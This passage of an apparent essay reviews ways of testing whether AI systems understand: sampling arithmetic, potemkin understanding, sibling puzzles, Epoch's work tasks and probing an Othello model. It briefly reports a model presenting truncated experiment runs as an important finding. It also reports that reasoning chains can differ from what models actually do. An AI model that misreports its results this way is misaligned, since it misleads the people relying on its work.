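Bieger and Thórisson accept that a system without understanding could pass some of the tests, but think it unlikely to pass all four. This seems too optimistic for a device as small as the press. A four-row table, the rule about the latest change and a search through the possible wirings would together pass every test above. The table has a row for every combination of guard and button, so it describes all of the gate's behaviour except the delay, leaving very little for understanding to add.

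Their claim is more plausible for larger devices. A circuit with 20 inputs needs a table of 2²⁰ rows, or about a million, and one with 100 inputs needs more than 10³⁰. A complete table is impractical at that size, and a trick that works for one test is unlikely to help with the other three. Block's look-up machine is a poor explanation for good conversation in any real system for the same reason.

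### What the prototype learned

Thórisson and colleagues also used an architecture called AERA to build a system that fits the theory. The AERA agent began with a small "seed" that specified its most basic sensations and its goals, one for the role of interviewer and four for the role of interviewee. It then watched two people hold television-style interviews for 20 hours. As it watched, it formed many small models in which one observed event causes another, and scored them by how well their predictions matched what happened next.

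Afterwards it took part in interviews with people, as both interviewer and interviewee. It could work out what "it", "this" and "that" referred to, follow and use four kinds of gesture, such as pointing and looking at an object, take turns in conversation and keep to a time limit. The researchers recorded 73 utterances and found four minor grammatical errors, but no errors in the other skills.

These results are impressive for a system that started with no information about grammar or gestures, but the experiment tested a narrow ability. The agent asked whether making a plastic or a glass bottle releases more greenhouse gases. It may well have understood how to ask a guest a question, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it understood greenhouse gases.

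Thórisson and colleagues consider prediction and goal achievement clearly demonstrated, but explanation and re-creation only partly demonstrated. They argue for explanation on the grounds that the agent's models are readable, so anyone can look up which causes it links to which effects. This does not meet the standard of the 2017 paper, because the agent never had to pick out the relevant cause itself.

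### Counting the questions in a recipe

The AERA agent's examiners tested it after it had finished learning, but *An Experiment in Measuring Understanding* (Steels, Verheyen and van Trijp, 2022) tries to measure understanding while it is still developing. The paper treats understanding as the process of building a detailed model from incomplete information. Its example is a recipe for almond cookies, which leaves out far more than most cooks notice. The first instruction, to beat the butter and sugar together until light and fluffy, mentions neither a bowl nor a whisk.

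Their program turns these gaps into explicit questions and tries to answer them:

1. The word "beat" calls up a frame, a template for beating with slots for the tool, the container, the things to be beaten and the moment to stop. Each slot is a question.
2. The frame supplies some provisional answers itself. Unless the recipe indicates otherwise, the tool is a whisk.
3. Grammar shows that some questions have the same answer. What the cook should beat is the butter and sugar from the list of ingredients, so the program links those questions.
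4. A mental simulation works through the actions in order and records their results, such as a bowl that now contains a mixture of butter and sugar.
5. A record of what the recipe has already mentioned helps the program to work out what a later phrase, such as "the butter", refers to.

The program has to move back and forth between the steps and the whole recipe, because the meaning of each step depends partly on the recipe they make up. It reaches what Steels and colleagues call narrative closure when it has the information it needs to answer the main question, how to make almond cookies.

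For the complete recipe, the program's sources of information contributed as follows:

| Source | Questions raised | Answers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The language of the recipe | 159 | 77 |
| Stored knowledge of kitchens and cooking | 141 | 102 |
| Record of what the recipe has mentioned | 37 | 25 |
| Mental simulation | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 337 | 284 |

The program answered 84% of its questions, but only about a quarter of the answers came from the language of the recipe. According to Steels and colleagues, the questions it left unanswered were about what to do with the used bowls.

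The figures help show where a model's information comes from, but they are a weak measure of how good the model is. They include wrong answers as well as correct ones. A program with fewer slots in its frames would also raise fewer questions, and might answer all of them. People designed every frame by hand, so the knowledge that beating requires a tool came from them.

The count also leaves out any question that the program fails to raise. The recipe doesn't tell the cook to take the tray out of the oven, and the program had no common-sense knowledge to supply this step. A cook who lacked that knowledge would burn the cookies, but the program still reached closure because its model contained a baking tray with the desired cookies on it.

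Steels and colleagues list other possible measures, including how many parts of the model remain unconnected, how many ambiguities remain and how much of the model conflicts with background knowledge. Van Trijp, Beuls and Van Eecke (2024) later studied the same recipe in *The Proof is in the Almond Cookies*. They use the model's structure to measure how well a system understands its task and to improve a robot's planning.

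### A good average and almost no ridiculous answers

In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) judge a system's understanding by how well it would answer questions, regardless of its internal models. They follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing is only our idea of its practical effects. In their view, if two systems would answer every question equally well, there is no further fact about which one understands.

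On their definition, a system always understands some particular scope, which is a set of questions together with the probability that an examiner will ask each one. The scope should include natural rewordings, so that a system cannot pass by recognising one form of words. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 is ridiculous. The system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

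- Its average score is at least as high as a passing grade, such as 0.7.
- The probability that it gives a ridiculous answer is below a very small limit.

The test allows wrong answers, and it also allows "I don't know". That reply may be ridiculous when the question is 1 + 1, but it can deserve a high score when nobody knows the answer.

The second condition matters because a high average can hide terrible mistakes. An accountant who got 98 of 100 tax returns exactly right but entered the client's telephone number as income on the other two would have an excellent average, but people would doubt that she understood tax returns. Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow some ridiculous answers, because people who understand a subject have occasional lapses and no finite test could prove that a system will never have one.

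### How many questions are enough?

An examiner can rarely ask every question in a scope, so she has to choose some at random. Suppose that a system gives a ridiculous answer to a share r of all questions. The chance that n random questions will reveal none of them is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 1%, a test of 100 questions has a 37% chance of revealing nothing, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. An examiner who wants that chance to be no more than 5% needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives

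n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So she needs 299 questions. If the system gives no ridiculous answers, she can say with 95% confidence that its rate of ridiculous answers is below 1%. If she decides beforehand to allow one, she needs 473 questions. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, she needs 2,995 questions with no ridiculous answers.

The examiner's 95% confidence describes how reliable her method is. If she gave the test to many systems that answered ridiculously 1% of the time, fewer than 5 in 100 would finish without a ridiculous answer. The machine's own confidence doesn't enter the calculation, so it could write "60% sure" or "99% sure" beside every answer without changing the result. The figure is also not the probability that the machine understands. Someone who thinks Block's look-up machine understands nothing could accept the arithmetic and still say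 that a system with a perfect record does not understand.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest a much lower limit than 1% for the rate of ridiculous answers. At their limit of about 0.05%, a system would have a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without giving one. Showing that a system meets this limit takes nearly 6,000 answers, none of them ridiculous. After 1,000 such answers, the examiner could only put the rate below 0.3%, and the result would be inconclusive under their procedure.

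It takes fewer questions to establish a system's average score than to establish how often it gives ridiculous answers. A system that averages 0.9 over 100 questions almost certainly has a true average above 0.8. As a rule of thumb, Leyton-Brown and Shoham recommend 1,000 questions for the average and 10,000 for ridiculous answers. If paying a person to assess each answer costs $10, 10,000 answers cost $100,000, and developers would have to pay again whenever they retrained the model.

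These figures apply only to questions drawn in the same way from the same scope. If an examiner drew only the whole seconds listed in LOOK-UP's table of falls, the program could easily give 299 sensible answers in a row. If she drew times to the nearest tenth of a second, about nine in ten would be missing from the table. Leyton-Brown and Shoham can reply that no natural subject is as small as a list of whole seconds. But somebody still has to write the questions, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that people may leave out the ones that seem too obvious to ask.

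A system's explanations can shorten the test. Suppose that half of a scope is multiplication and half is literature, and the system states a correct procedure for multiplying. The examiner can then ask only about literature. In Leyton-Brown and Shoham's example, each literature question replaces about four questions from the full scope for estimating the average score, and about two for estimating the rate of ridiculous answers.

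This saving assumes that the system used the procedure it stated and would use it every time. In Chacón Sartori's experiment, a model's explanations and its successful actions often did not match, which is a good reason to check both. Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept only precise procedures, such as code or an equation, because a convincing paragraph may be worthless. In November 2023 they told ChatGPT that event B happened during event A, and that event C started after A did and ended before B did. They asked whether B or C started first, though either order fits these facts. ChatGPT replied that C must have started after B because it ended before B, but ending earlier does not imply starting later.

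A 2024 paper concluded that language models did not understand any subject large enough to be interesting, although most could pass a test on a subject as small as the capitals of countries.

### Turning information into a new ability

A system might answer even 10,000 questions mostly by recalling what people have already written. *Turing Test 2.0* (Mappouras, 2025) proposes testing whether a system can produce something that nobody gave it. Mappouras presents the test as a threshold for general intelligence, but also treats failure as a sign that a system does not understand its own answers.

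He distinguishes functional information, which a system can use to do something, from non-functional information, which it has but cannot use. In Searle's Chinese room, the rulebook is functional information, while the meaning of the Chinese notes is non-functional, so a note explaining how to escape would not help the man inside.

Mappouras's main example of crossing the threshold is Alan Turing's work on Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Turing knew how the machine worked and had the intercepted messages, but it had too many possible settings to try them all each day. He noticed that certain phrases, such as those in weather reports, were likely to recur, and used them to narrow the search. The pattern was already in the messages, and it became functional when he saw how to use it.

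A test of this kind has to follow three rules:

1. The system already has the information it needs for the task.
2. It cannot yet use that information to do the task.
3. Nobody gives it anything further, except to tell it whether an attempt has succeeded.

The system passes if it becomes able to do the task and can do it consistently from then on. Passing any one such test is enough to show understanding, but failing one is not conclusive.

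Mappouras asked four chatbots from early 2025 to draw a clock showing half past six and a stop sign with six sides. The chatbots could describe where the hands should point and what a hexagon is, but none could draw the pictures reliably. He chose these tasks because most clocks in photographs show about ten past ten and stop signs have eight sides, so the training data probably contained few direct examples of what he asked for.

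The test depends heavily on that "probably". If a chatbot draws the clock correctly, an examiner cannot easily tell whether it worked out the position of the hands or had seen similar pictures in training. Mappouras accepts that developers could close such gaps simply by adding data. A failure is also ambiguous, because many people who understand hexagons draw them badly, and a system may likewise have a good description but a poor way of turning it into a picture.

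ChatGPT sometimes drew the hexagonal sign after hints and corrections, but failed again in a new conversation, so Mappouras did not count it as a pass. For a chatbot with fixed weights and no memory of earlier conversations, this demand for consistency is partly a test of memory. Such a chatbot begins each conversation in the same state, so it cannot keep a new ability, however it gained it, whereas Turing could remember what he had noticed the day before.

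Mappouras proposes two stricter versions that depend less on guesses about the training data. In one, developers train a model only on music from before a certain date, perhaps around 1800, and see whether it can compose in a style invented later. In the other, a model produces all the training data for its successor, and the successor has to solve something the original could not. He notes that models trained repeatedly on such data have tended to get worse.

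But his third rule allows feedback on whether an attempt succeeded, and reinforcement learning can work with little more than that. The model that practised combining two invented functions, and then got better at combining three or more, seems to come close to what he asks for. Whether it passed depends on whether a model that can apply each function separately already counts as able to combine them.

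### From a result to a claim

Even a well-designed test leaves people free to claim too much. A developer might report that a model passed an exam on heart disease and conclude that it understands medicine. Chen and colleagues propose a procedure for getting from evidence to a claim:

1. Specify the system. It could be a whole class of models, one trained model, that model with access to tools or helpful prompts, or a model and a person considered together.
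2. Specify the target, since a system may understand one part of a subject and not another.
3. Choose an account of understanding, whether based on models, abilities or both, and add any requirements about history or experience.
4. Check that the evidence is of the right kind and covers the whole claim. If it does not, narrow the system or the target.
5. State whether the system understands the target.

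The evidence supports a reasonable claim that the AERA agent, after its 20 hours of watching, has a fairly accurate model of turn-taking, gestures and reference in television-style interviews. It does not support the broader claim that the agent understands conversation, because the researchers tested it only on such interviews. On its designers' model-based account, the 73 utterances are indirect evidence of understanding, and the agent's models, which anyone can read, are more direct evidence.

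Skipping the third step can lead to disputes like the one between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode. Chen and colleagues also imagine four scientists arguing over whether a system understands anxiety. One has found features of anxiety represented inside it, another cites its excellent test scores, a third has studied how it learned, and a fourth considers whether it experiences anxiety. More evidence of any one kind will not settle the argument until they say what they mean by understanding.

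The procedure does not determine which account of understanding is right, and a developer could abuse it by trying different accounts and narrowing the target until the system counts as understanding it. For example, LOOK-UP understands its own table if understanding a table means printing its rows. A simple safeguard would be to write down the system, the target and the account before running any tests.

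### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | What it tests | Account of understanding | What could fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thórisson and colleagues | Prediction, goal achievement, explanation and re-creation | Model-based, with behaviour as evidence | A complete table and a few tricks, if the target is small |
| Steels and colleagues | Questions raised and answered while a model is being built | Model-based | Wrong answers, and questions that the program never raises |
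| Leyton-Brown and Shoham | Average score and rate of ridiculous answers over a scope | Ability-based | A scope that leaves out revealing questions; for critics, Block's look-up machine |
| Mappouras | Turning information a system already has into a lasting new ability | Mainly ability-based | Training data that already contained the solution |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether the evidence fits the claim | Whichever the claimant chooses and states | An account or target chosen to suit the result |

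An examiner could combine some of these proposals. Bieger and Thórisson describe what kinds of question to ask, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham work out how many. Suppose the AERA agent's 73 utterances had been answers to independent random questions, and none was ridiculous. The examiner could say with 95% confidence only that the rate of ridiculous answers was below about 4%. To get below 1%, she would need another 226 answers, none of them ridiculous. That is manageable for predictions, which a computer can often check, but setting and marking 299 different re-creation tasks would be laborious.

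## Can models use the concepts they can explain?

Writing and marking hundreds of new questions is slow, so developers often give models existing exams, such as university entrance exams, medical exams and mathematics competitions. Teachers trust these exams because someone who does well on a few dozen questions can usually answer many others on the same subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask why this is true of people and whether the same reason applies to language models.

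### Why a short exam can be enough

They answer that people misunderstand things in only a few, predictable ways. Suppose a teacher defines a haiku as a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. A pupil who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question can reveal the mistake. Hardly anyone would use 5-7-5 for poems about frogs and 5-8-5 for poems about snow. A model that did might pass the teacher's test without understanding the concept.

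The argument also has a mathematical form. Let X be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function, f, that gives each item x in X a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it does not. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The interpretations that people can have, right or wrong, form the set F_h, and those that language models can have form the set F_l. A keystone set, S, is a minimal set of items for which the following holds:

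if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, a person who gets every item in S right must have the whole concept right. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every item in a keystone set right but f ≠ f\*, and each item that it gets wrong is a potemkin. (The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.)

To see how this works, suppose that people could make only two mistakes about haikus, believing in 5-8-5 or accepting any poem of three lines:

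| Is this poem a haiku? | Correct answer | Person who believes in 5-8-5 | Person who accepts any three lines | A model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5-8-5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6-6-5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because both mistaken people get it wrong. The model gets it right but also accepts the 6-6-5 poem, which is therefore a potemkin. The other two poems together form another keystone set, which the model would have failed. Either set is enough to tell whether a person understands, so a teacher would have no reason to prefer the one that also works for the model.

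Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams for people are valid tests of models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do (F_l = F_h). The exams would also be valid if models made only some of the mistakes people make. These claims follow from the definitions, so the main question is whether models make mistakes that people never make.

### Defining a concept and using it

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. Each model defined each concept once, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

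The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. The potemkin rate is based on the share of these questions that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly.

| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generation | Invent a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
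| Editing | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers. A model that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would get half of them wrong, so doubling gives it a rate of 1. The 0.55 could come from a model that guessed on 55% of the questions and knew the answers to the rest. It would get half of its guesses wrong, which is 27.5% of all the questions.

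Random guessing doesn't help a model complete a haiku, so only the classification rate needs adjusting. Some critics have halved all three rates, which makes the models look better than they were. Halving only the classification rate shows that the models were better at judging examples than at producing them, although the published rates seem to suggest the opposite.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, and when asked whether they rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers.

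Extra training in reasoning did not reliably close the gap. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained from DeepSeek-V3 to reason, had a lower rate than V3 in classification (0.47 against 0.57), about the same rate in generation, and a higher rate in editing (0.52 against 0.36). All seven models are old by now, and these figures are not estimates for the models of late 2026.

### Can people use what they can define?

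Many students can define a concept clearly but can't use it, contrary to what the argument assumes. For example, someone can memorise the definition of a Nash equilibrium just before an economics exam and then fail to find one in a simple game. Anderson's theory of skill begins with this kind of gap between stating instructions and carrying them out. People can also use concepts they can't easily define, since most people who use analogies every day would struggle to say what an analogy is.

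If so, a definition is often not a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues do not show that definitions meet their condition for a keystone for any of the 32 concepts. They write that "we have faith" that people who can clearly define a haiku have understood it. That seems reasonable for haikus, because the definition is practically a set of instructions for writing one, but much less so for Pareto optimality.

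They recognise part of the problem. We might not believe that a student understands the quadratic formula until we have seen her apply it a few times. So they also simulated tougher keystones, which a model passed only if it gave the right definition and classified several examples correctly. They then checked whether it could answer ten more questions about using the concept. Tougher keystones improved the results only modestly, which suggests that relying on a single definition was not the whole problem. Ten in a row is a severe standard, though. Someone who was right 90% of the time would get all ten right in only about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

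A better reply would be to give the same questions to people who can define the concepts. The researchers instead cite mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. These examples help to show that some of the failures are strange, but not how many. If economics students who could define strict dominance got 25% of the game theory questions wrong, the same error rate in a model would be little evidence that it misunderstands the concept in a way people don't.

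Some of the marking is also debatable. The examples of psychological biases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists hired online decided which biases each post showed. A post can easily be a borderline case of the sunk cost fallacy, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. But software marked the games that the models invented, and potemkin rates were high in all three subjects, so disputed labels cannot explain all of the errors.

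A model may also give a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the concept. GPT-4o may have had the concept of an ABAB rhyme scheme but been bad at finding a rhyme that fitted the line, like the swimming coach with the broken arm. It could tell afterwards that the words did not rhyme, which supports this reading. On an ability-based account, it would still not fully understand rhyme schemes, because people who understand them can write to one.

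### When a model disagrees with itself

A pupil who believed in 5-8-5 would at least be consistent. To test whether models were consistent, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each one to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked it in a separate conversation whether its own text was an example. Overall, the models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases, which the researchers again doubled to give an incoherence score of 0.22. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and OpenAI's o3-mini in only 1.5%.

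A second test covered many more subjects and needed no human graders. When a model answered a standard benchmark question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its answers. It also had to write slightly wrong answers and grade those, which it should have rejected. The models' grades conflicted with the expected ones 31% of the time (0.62 after doubling).

If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore regard the result as a lower limit on potemkins, because it misses cases where the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. But it is a lower limit on mistakes, and not every mistake is a potemkin. In the paper's own illustration, Claude correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's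 grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that the two were third cousins, then rejected that answer. Plenty of people who can define second cousins would also get confused by this question.

The two tests also rank the same models differently. Google's Gemini 2.0 contradicted itself in fewer than 5% of cases in the first test but in 43% in the second, close to the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4o, the most incoherent model in the first test, did much better than Gemini in the second. If both tests measured a general incoherence in how models represent concepts, their results should agree more closely. Perhaps the second test mainly measures how well a model can write and detect a subtle error.

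### Details that should not matter

Changing a question can also reveal whether a model has grasped what the answer depends on. In 2024, researchers at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a set of templates for school arithmetic problems that produce new versions with different names and numbers. The tested models' scores varied between versions and fell when the numbers changed. They fell much further when the researchers added a clause with a number that was supposed to be irrelevant. GPT-4o, the strongest of those models, dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. The researchers argued that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

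That argument is now much weaker. Apple did not release the problems with the added clauses, so a rerun in March 2026 used new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. With all of these included, the models' scores fell almost exactly as they had in the original study. But many of the clauses were arguably relevant. For example, a problem might ask for a basketball player's total points and mention that three of his baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers rather than three-pointers. A sensible solver might well subtract three points.

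Another model, GPT-5.5, classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as truly irrelevant. On those problems, the scores of the older GPT-4o, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 all fell by at most two percentage points, which could easily be chance. So most of the original drop seems to be due to ambiguous questions rather than a weakness that newer models have overcome.

The rerun has weaknesses too. A language model may label a clause ambiguous because it tends to mislead language models, so it would be better for people to decide which clauses are irrelevant. A second model kept about three times as many clauses, and the drop was still too small to distinguish from zero, which is somewhat reassuring. A fall of thirty points would have been obvious, but 117 problems are too few to rule out a fall of three or four.

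### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

A simpler puzzle is harder to dismiss as ambiguous. Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. In general, the answer is M + 1, where M is the number of Alice's sisters, and the number of brothers makes no difference. This assumes only that all the children have the same parents.

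In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave models four versions of this puzzle that differed only in the numbers, and ran each one at least 30 times. Most models averaged below 40% correct, and several never gave a correct answer. The best of the older chatbots, GPT-4o, averaged 59%. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another.

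The researchers then asked, for the same family, how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that had failed the original puzzle mostly did well on all three questions. The last question has the same answer as the original, M + 1, so these models could count the girls but often failed to identify all of them as the brother's sisters.

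This is better evidence for potemkins than most of the definition study. A person who forgets to count Alice will presumably do so whatever the numbers are, and will always answer M. It is hard to think of a human misunderstanding that depends on the number of sisters. A model that represented the family correctly should not behave this way either, so the result should trouble people who hold a model-based account as much as those who hold an ability-based one.

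The puzzle also shows how quickly such a test can stop being reliable. Nezhurina and colleagues made it public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, solved nearly every version but did badly on a related puzzle, not yet public, that featured both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspect that the original puzzle had got into its training data. When they trained a small open model on examples of the original, its score rose from almost nothing to nearly perfect on most versions, but it still failed the Alice and Bob puzzle. This shows that their explanation is possible, but a month is not much time for a puzzle to get into a model's training data, and the second puzzle may simply have been harder for the model.

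Models trained in reasoning did better on average, but the scores of most of the open ones still varied widely between versions. The next table compares three of them on a 2024 American mathematics competition and on a puzzle that replaces siblings with friends.

| Model | Mathematics competition | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

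The last model almost always failed the easier puzzle, which no one would guess from the competition scores alone. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much more consistent and got over 70% right across the friends puzzle and two harder ones, although the researchers could not rule out that the models had been trained on similar problems.

The paper appeared in January 2026, but it tested models from 2025 and earlier. It also uses one small family of puzzles, a limitation that Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge. For more recent models, a video game provides a rough version of the same check. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games of Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old, so the model's training data could include a great deal of writing about it. Epoch's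 researchers therefore also tested Astra on the sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of its games of the original and 35% of its games of the sequel, while the best human players win an estimated 85% and 95%. Astra's higher win rate in the sequel does not mean that it plays the new game better, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. However, a player that relied only on what people had written about the old game should have done worse.

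### Solving an open problem

Models can now solve problems much harder than puzzles about siblings. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this later model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and has helped to solve other long-standing open problems.

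Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* discusses the unit distance result alongside evidence that models often succeed by using shortcuts. Before answering, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, which looks like an explanation of how it reached the answer. But in 2025, computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's lab replaced correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Another group found that 30–60% of the steps in such chains had very little effect on the answer. Like the explanations in Chacón Sartori's optimisation tasks, these chains can differ from what the model does.

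Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that models mostly perform "approximate retrieval", a process somewhere between matching patterns and reasoning. On this view, the chain of thought works like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, and its exact words may hardly matter. The model would then combine pieces that resemble reasoning it has seen. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses much of the critical research. He says an earlier set of failures, also reported by Apple researchers, came from a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.

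The solution to the unit distance problem was new, so no one could have retrieved it whole. Its pieces may well have existed already, but combining known pieces in a way that no one else has managed is also a large part of what mathematicians do. A proof is also useful as evidence because other people can check each step without knowing how its author thought of it, so doubts about the chain of thought do not apply to the proof.

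On an ability-based account, a new proof is therefore about the best behavioural evidence of understanding available, at least for the mathematics it concerns, because the model has to use many concepts together correctly, which takes much more than reciting a definition. Someone with a model-based account could still ask how the system found the proof, but should also regard it as strong evidence, because a table of old answers could not have supplied it. Neither has to conclude that the model understands mathematics as a whole. A proof also has to contain its reasons, which is not true of a correct medical diagnosis. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that the right reasons matter for trusting a system, including in subjects where people can't check the results.

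### A day at the office

Epoch AI got very different results when it tested models on its own work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks that its staff do, in areas such as graphic design, research planning and short reports. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model received its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee, and had one attempt without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The researchers still count that as failure, because they would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had handed it in.

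In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs ended before giving any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Astra could probably explain why this is a mistake, since a run that is cut off before it answers does not show what the model can do. But no question told it to look for that problem, and Charney and Reder proposed that, for people, recognising when to use a skill is part of having it.

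Newer models did not change the overall result. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Yet none of the six models that Hong (2026) tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index but scored 17 percentage points lower on the real work. Models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work may not help much.

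The tasks change over time. Hong and colleagues had already removed one, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. So "none of the tasks" is partly a result of keeping the tasks that models still fail.

### Would people pass?

Most people would also fail Epoch's tasks, and nearly everyone would be unable to solve the unit distance problem. A nurse can understand the world without being able to design a research project. Even a good new employee would probably need corrections before their work met the standard, and a test that allows only one attempt does not show whether a model could learn from the same corrections.

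Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a harder test of the same kind, which has this problem in an extreme form. Models had to invent a new way of training AI systems, and the target was the improvement achieved by a technique in a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts reached 15% of that improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This shows a limit on what the models can do, but the researchers chose a technique that had worked, and most human specialists who spent the same money on their own ideas might not have reached 15% either.

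A more informative question is whether the same person would pass one test and fail the other. Many excellent mathematicians make terrible charts, so it isn't strange for a model to prove theorems and produce a cluttered graphic. A scientist who could explain why unfinished runs prove nothing might still overlook them when she was tired or hadn't looked at the data. If she did it regularly, her colleagues would doubt her understanding of experiments, however well she lectured on them. They could reasonably judge Astra the same way.

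People also fail to use things they have just learned. Most participants in Gick and Holyoak's tumour experiment needed a hint before they used what they had read. Hints would be useful in tests of models too. If Astra corrected its report as soon as someone asked whether all the runs had finished, it would seem to have the concept but not to have noticed that it applied. If it defended the finding, its textbook explanation of the mistake would be much weaker evidence that it has the concept.

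## What does looking inside a model add?

Asking Astra whether all the runs had finished could show, from its behaviour, whether it had a concept that it had failed to use. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look for the concept itself. LOOK-UP and EQUATION are easy to inspect, since anyone who opens them will find a table in LOOK-UP and a formula in EQUATION. Opening a neural network reveals only millions or billions of numbers, so researchers have had to invent ways to work out what they do.

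### Reading a network and altering it

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations change with every input. Researchers can train a simple probe, like the one that predicted how often a model would be right, to find other information in those activations. To test whether a network detects that a text is about a politician, they could collect its activations for many texts, label each text "politician" or "no politician", and train the probe to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe also labels new texts correctly, the activations contain that information.

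The simplest probes are linear. If x is the list of activations, a linear probe calculates

w · x + b

which means that it multiplies each activation by a weight from the list w, adds up the results and then adds a constant, b. A score above zero counts as "politician" and a score below zero as "no politician". The choice of examples matters a great deal. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, a probe trained on badly chosen texts may learn to detect politics, or people in general.

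Even a perfect probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. A used-car dealer can estimate a car's mileage from the wear on its pedals, but fitting new pedals would not change the odometer reading. Researchers therefore also carry out interventions, in which they change the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. The swaps that raised and lowered Gemma's stated confidence were interventions.

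### A board that nobody described

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to continue such lists. They gave it no rules or board, and represented the 60 possible moves as arbitrary symbols. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check that it had not just memorised games, they trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the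 four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games that did begin with C5 was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probes, which were small neural networks themselves, got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got 26% wrong when applied to an untrained network. Without this comparison, getting 74% of squares right might sound like evidence that a network had learned something.

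Linear probes did much worse, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so any pattern that stood for black would have to reverse after every move. When the researchers relabelled the squares this way, linear probes got up to 99.6% of them right.

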